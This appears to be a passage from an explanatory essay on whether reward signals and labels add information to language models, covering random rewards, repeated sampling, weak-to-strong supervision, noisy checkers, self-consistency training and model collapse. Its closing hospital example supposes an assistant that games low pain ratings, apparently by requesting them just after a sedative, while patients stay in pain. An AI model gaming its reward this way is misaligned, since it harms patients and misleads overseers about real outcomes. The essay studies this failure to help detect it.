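Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs raised a model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics, so it seems to have worked by getting the model to practise a kind of behaviour it already had.

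They also prove that a reward of this kind carries no information about which answers are correct. The training program never uses the answers, so training would go the same way if different answers were correct. This holds only if nobody uses the correct answers to choose which run to keep. Picking the best of 32 runs by test score can convey up to 5 bits of information, which may be enough to select a useful behavior. The average score over all runs is therefore a fairer measure than the best score.

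Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and some existing skill explains the gains on new problems. In both cases the model already had the information it needed, but it had not been elicited.

When random rewards fail to improve a model, the result is harder to interpret. The OLMo-2 copy that gained 79.5 points from correct rewards gained almost nothing from random ones, so correctness clearly mattered. But the answers to arithmetic problems follow from the questions, so even here the correct rewards helped the model extract those answers without adding information.

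### Repeated sampling

Another way to find out what a model could already do is to let it try many times. If it has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

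Suppose a test has two problems, and the untrained model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training on rewards, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average score from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the easier one.

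Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at Minerva, a mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. The untrained models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied made models more reliable without giving them new ways of reasoning.

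In the same study, training on solutions written by a stronger model often did raise the number of problems a model could solve with many attempts. Repeated sampling can therefore show that a source adds information.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. A set of 1,024 random guesses at an AIME answer has about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had answered correctly. The untrained model had answered seven such AIME problems correctly. Its reasoning was ambiguous for one, and it had written at least one sound solution for five of the other six. It had also done so for 24 of 25 hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

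A sound solution that turns up once in 1,024 attempts isn't much use if nobody can tell which one it is. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, which the rewards supply during training. The rewards therefore helped the model select from what it could already produce, and the result doesn't show that they contributed nothing.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time and call for better exploration and longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that models can go beyond their starting point if trained on a planned sequence of tasks. Wu and colleagues found some earlier evidence for this in the experiments on random arithmetic, where training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. But 16 is a small number, since untrained models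 in Yue and colleagues' study often needed many more attempts to catch up.

Repeated sampling is useless for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is in pain, because a model that answers at random will almost certainly be right at least once in ten attempts. Researchers have to measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer instead.

### Training without outside labels

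If correct labels only bring out what a model knows, the model might be able to produce labels that do this too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. In their method, a model labels a set of examples itself. It searches for labels that it can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For example, marking two different answers to the same sum as correct would be a contradiction. The model then trains on these labels.

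They tried this on checking solutions to mathematics problems, recognising common misconceptions and choosing the more helpful of two replies. Training on the model's own labels worked about as well as training on correct labels, and better than training on labels from crowd workers. The model computed its labels from what it already had, so by the data processing inequality they added no information about the target. If correct labels do no better, they probably didn't add any information the model lacked either.

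The method fails when nothing in the model indicates which labels people want. Wen and colleagues tried it with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than chance. A model can rank poems consistently in many ways, and only the person with the preference can say which ranking is hers. Likewise, a patient who calls any pain below a 6 "nothing" would have to say so. Labels can also be perfectly consistent and all wrong, so researchers still need some correct answers to check them against.

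### Weak supervisors of strong models

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They wanted to know what might happen when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling here is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60%.

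The students regularly outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after training on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, with training that also favored its own confident answers. The results were much weaker when the students predicted which chatbot replies people prefer.

If a student model is more accurate than the labels it was trained on, the extra accuracy must come from somewhere else, so the design is good evidence that the strong model already had relevant knowledge. But GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like these. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this might make its knowledge easier to bring out than knowledge of something no person has ever understood.

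Strong models can outperform weak supervisors partly because random mistakes cancel out. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, with no other pattern to its errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that the useful part of the reward then shrinks to

1 − a − b

of its full strength. If both fractions are 40%, a fifth of the signal remains, and it still points the right way. In one study they describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Not every model is this robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

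Mistakes with a pattern do more harm than mistakes without one. In another study in the survey, training with AI judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the model worse, while training with judges right at least 92% of the time improved it. The studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that training with a judge that is right four times in five can give worse results than training with a reward that is right three times in five, if the model can learn what makes the judge go wrong.

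Another study in the survey used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy across five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower when a tenth of the answers were wrong, and only 9.8 points lower when all of them were. This also suggests that much of what a model gains from training on mathematics doesn't depend on the answers being correct.

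### A model's own answers and its own text

The extreme case is a system that supplies its own training signal, such as a model rewarded for matching its own most common answer. Agreement among a model's answers is some evidence that they are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem and found that the most frequent answers were generally right, the rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be right or wrong.

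Such rewards can be right even when the majority is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a model's eight attempts give 15, 15, 3, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 44. The majority answer, 15, is wrong, but the program correctly gives no reward to the other six attempts. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

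Training of this kind raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some of that gain may come from memorization, because Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete a fifth of those problems word for word when given the first 60% of each.

Longer training on large datasets gave worse results. In one run that Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another study, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. Average scores can also hide losses. Across three models, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and added it for only 0.7%, although the score for a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Agreement makes a model more consistent, which raises its score on problems it usually gets right and removes its occasional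 successes on others.

A small amount of outside evidence prevented much of this. In one study, the model earned a reward for a majority answer only if it could also prove that answer in Lean. Its average score was 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers. In another study, correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random.

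Models can also train on their own text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained several generations of a language model, each on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense.

Rare facts can disappear when one model is trained on another's text. Suppose one patient in 100 gets *more* pain from a drug, and a model that has learned this generates 100 imaginary patient notes. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the reaction. If those notes are the next model's only source about the drug, it will have no information about the reaction, and neither will any model that learns about the drug only from its text. Two or three notes may also mention the reaction by chance, which makes it look more common than it is. That error can reverse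 in later generations, but a complete loss is permanent.

Shumailov and colleagues found that the decline was much smaller when a tenth of the original data stayed in the mix. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add generated text to the data they already have instead of replacing it. In their experiments, this kept errors from growing without limit. Developers can therefore avoid the collapse by keeping data from a source outside the model.

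Real data and outside checks protect against different losses. Notes about real patients can restore a reaction that the model no longer generates. A checker can only accept or reject the model's output, so it can't restore a reaction that never appears there.

### A procedure, applied to pain reports

Together, these designs suggest a way to test a source:

1. Name the target, and choose a reference measurement that doesn't come from the source.
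2. Fix what the system already has. Save a copy of the model, list its inputs and find the prompt that gets the most out of it.
3. Hold out new cases that the model cannot have seen.
4. Train matched copies with the source, without it and with a control signal that looks the same but says nothing about individual cases.
5. Measure the gain on the new cases, and repeat each training run several times.
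6. Optimise hard against the source and measure again.

Suppose a hospital introduces a new painkiller and wants to know whether patients' ratings are worth collecting. All the numbers in this example are invented. The target is whether a patient is still in pain an hour after a dose. The source is the patient's 0-to-10 pain rating, entered on a tablet. For the reference measurement, a nurse who hasn't seen the rating asks her detailed questions about the pain and what it stops her from doing. Her answers are also self-reports, but without them the study could show only that tablet ratings predict other tablet ratings.

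The hospital trains copies of the assistant on 2,000 patients treated before June and tests them on 1,000 treated later. Of the later patients, 40% are still in pain after an hour, so someone who knew only that figure would have 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each patient. Every copy receives the patient's notes, pulse and dose, and gives a probability that she is in pain. The table shows each copy's average penalty for its probabilities, using base-2 logarithms, which is its remaining uncertainty in bits.

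| Copy of the assistant | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with the best prompt | 1.00 |
| Trained on extra notes | 0.99 |
| Trained on ratings shuffled between patients | 0.97 |
| Trained on ratings from patients taking older drugs | 0.91 |
| Trained on ratings from patients taking the new drug | 0.85 |
| The same, and given the test patient's own rating | 0.45 |

Shuffled ratings help slightly because they still show how often the drug works overall. Ratings from older drugs remove another 0.06 bits, although they contain nothing about the new one. They may have taught the assistant which patients tend to stay in pain, or got it to use what it had already learned from medical text. To find out which, the hospital could train another copy on labels the assistant produces itself. If that copy also reached 0.91, the older ratings probably only brought out what the assistant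 already knew.

Ratings from the new drug remove a further 0.06 bits. If repeated runs of the same training differ by 0.05 bits, the hospital needs more runs to tell whether that gain is real. The patient's own rating removes 0.40 bits, far more than all the training did.

No experiment of this kind can prove that the notes lack the information, because a better prompt or a stronger model might get more out of them. The case that they lack it also depends on how the data were collected. Here, the notes end before the drug takes effect, and the person who took it gives the rating afterwards.

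So far the assistant has only predicted pain. The hospital now lets it recommend treatments in a closely supervised trial and rewards it for low pain ratings. Nurses keep interviewing patients, but the assistant's reward doesn't depend on what they find.

| Training steps | Average rating | Still in pain, by interview | Information the rating adds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 40% | 0.40 |
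| 500 | 3.8 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 37% | 0.12 |

For the first 500 steps, ratings and pain fall together. After that, the ratings keep falling while more patients are in pain, perhaps because the assistant has learned to ask for a rating just after a sedative. The rating has also lost most of its information, and the hospital could not have discovered this from records collected before the trial. For much the same reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The hospital should use the version from step 500 and keep interviewing some patients, because going by the ratings alone, it would have chosen the version from step 5,000.
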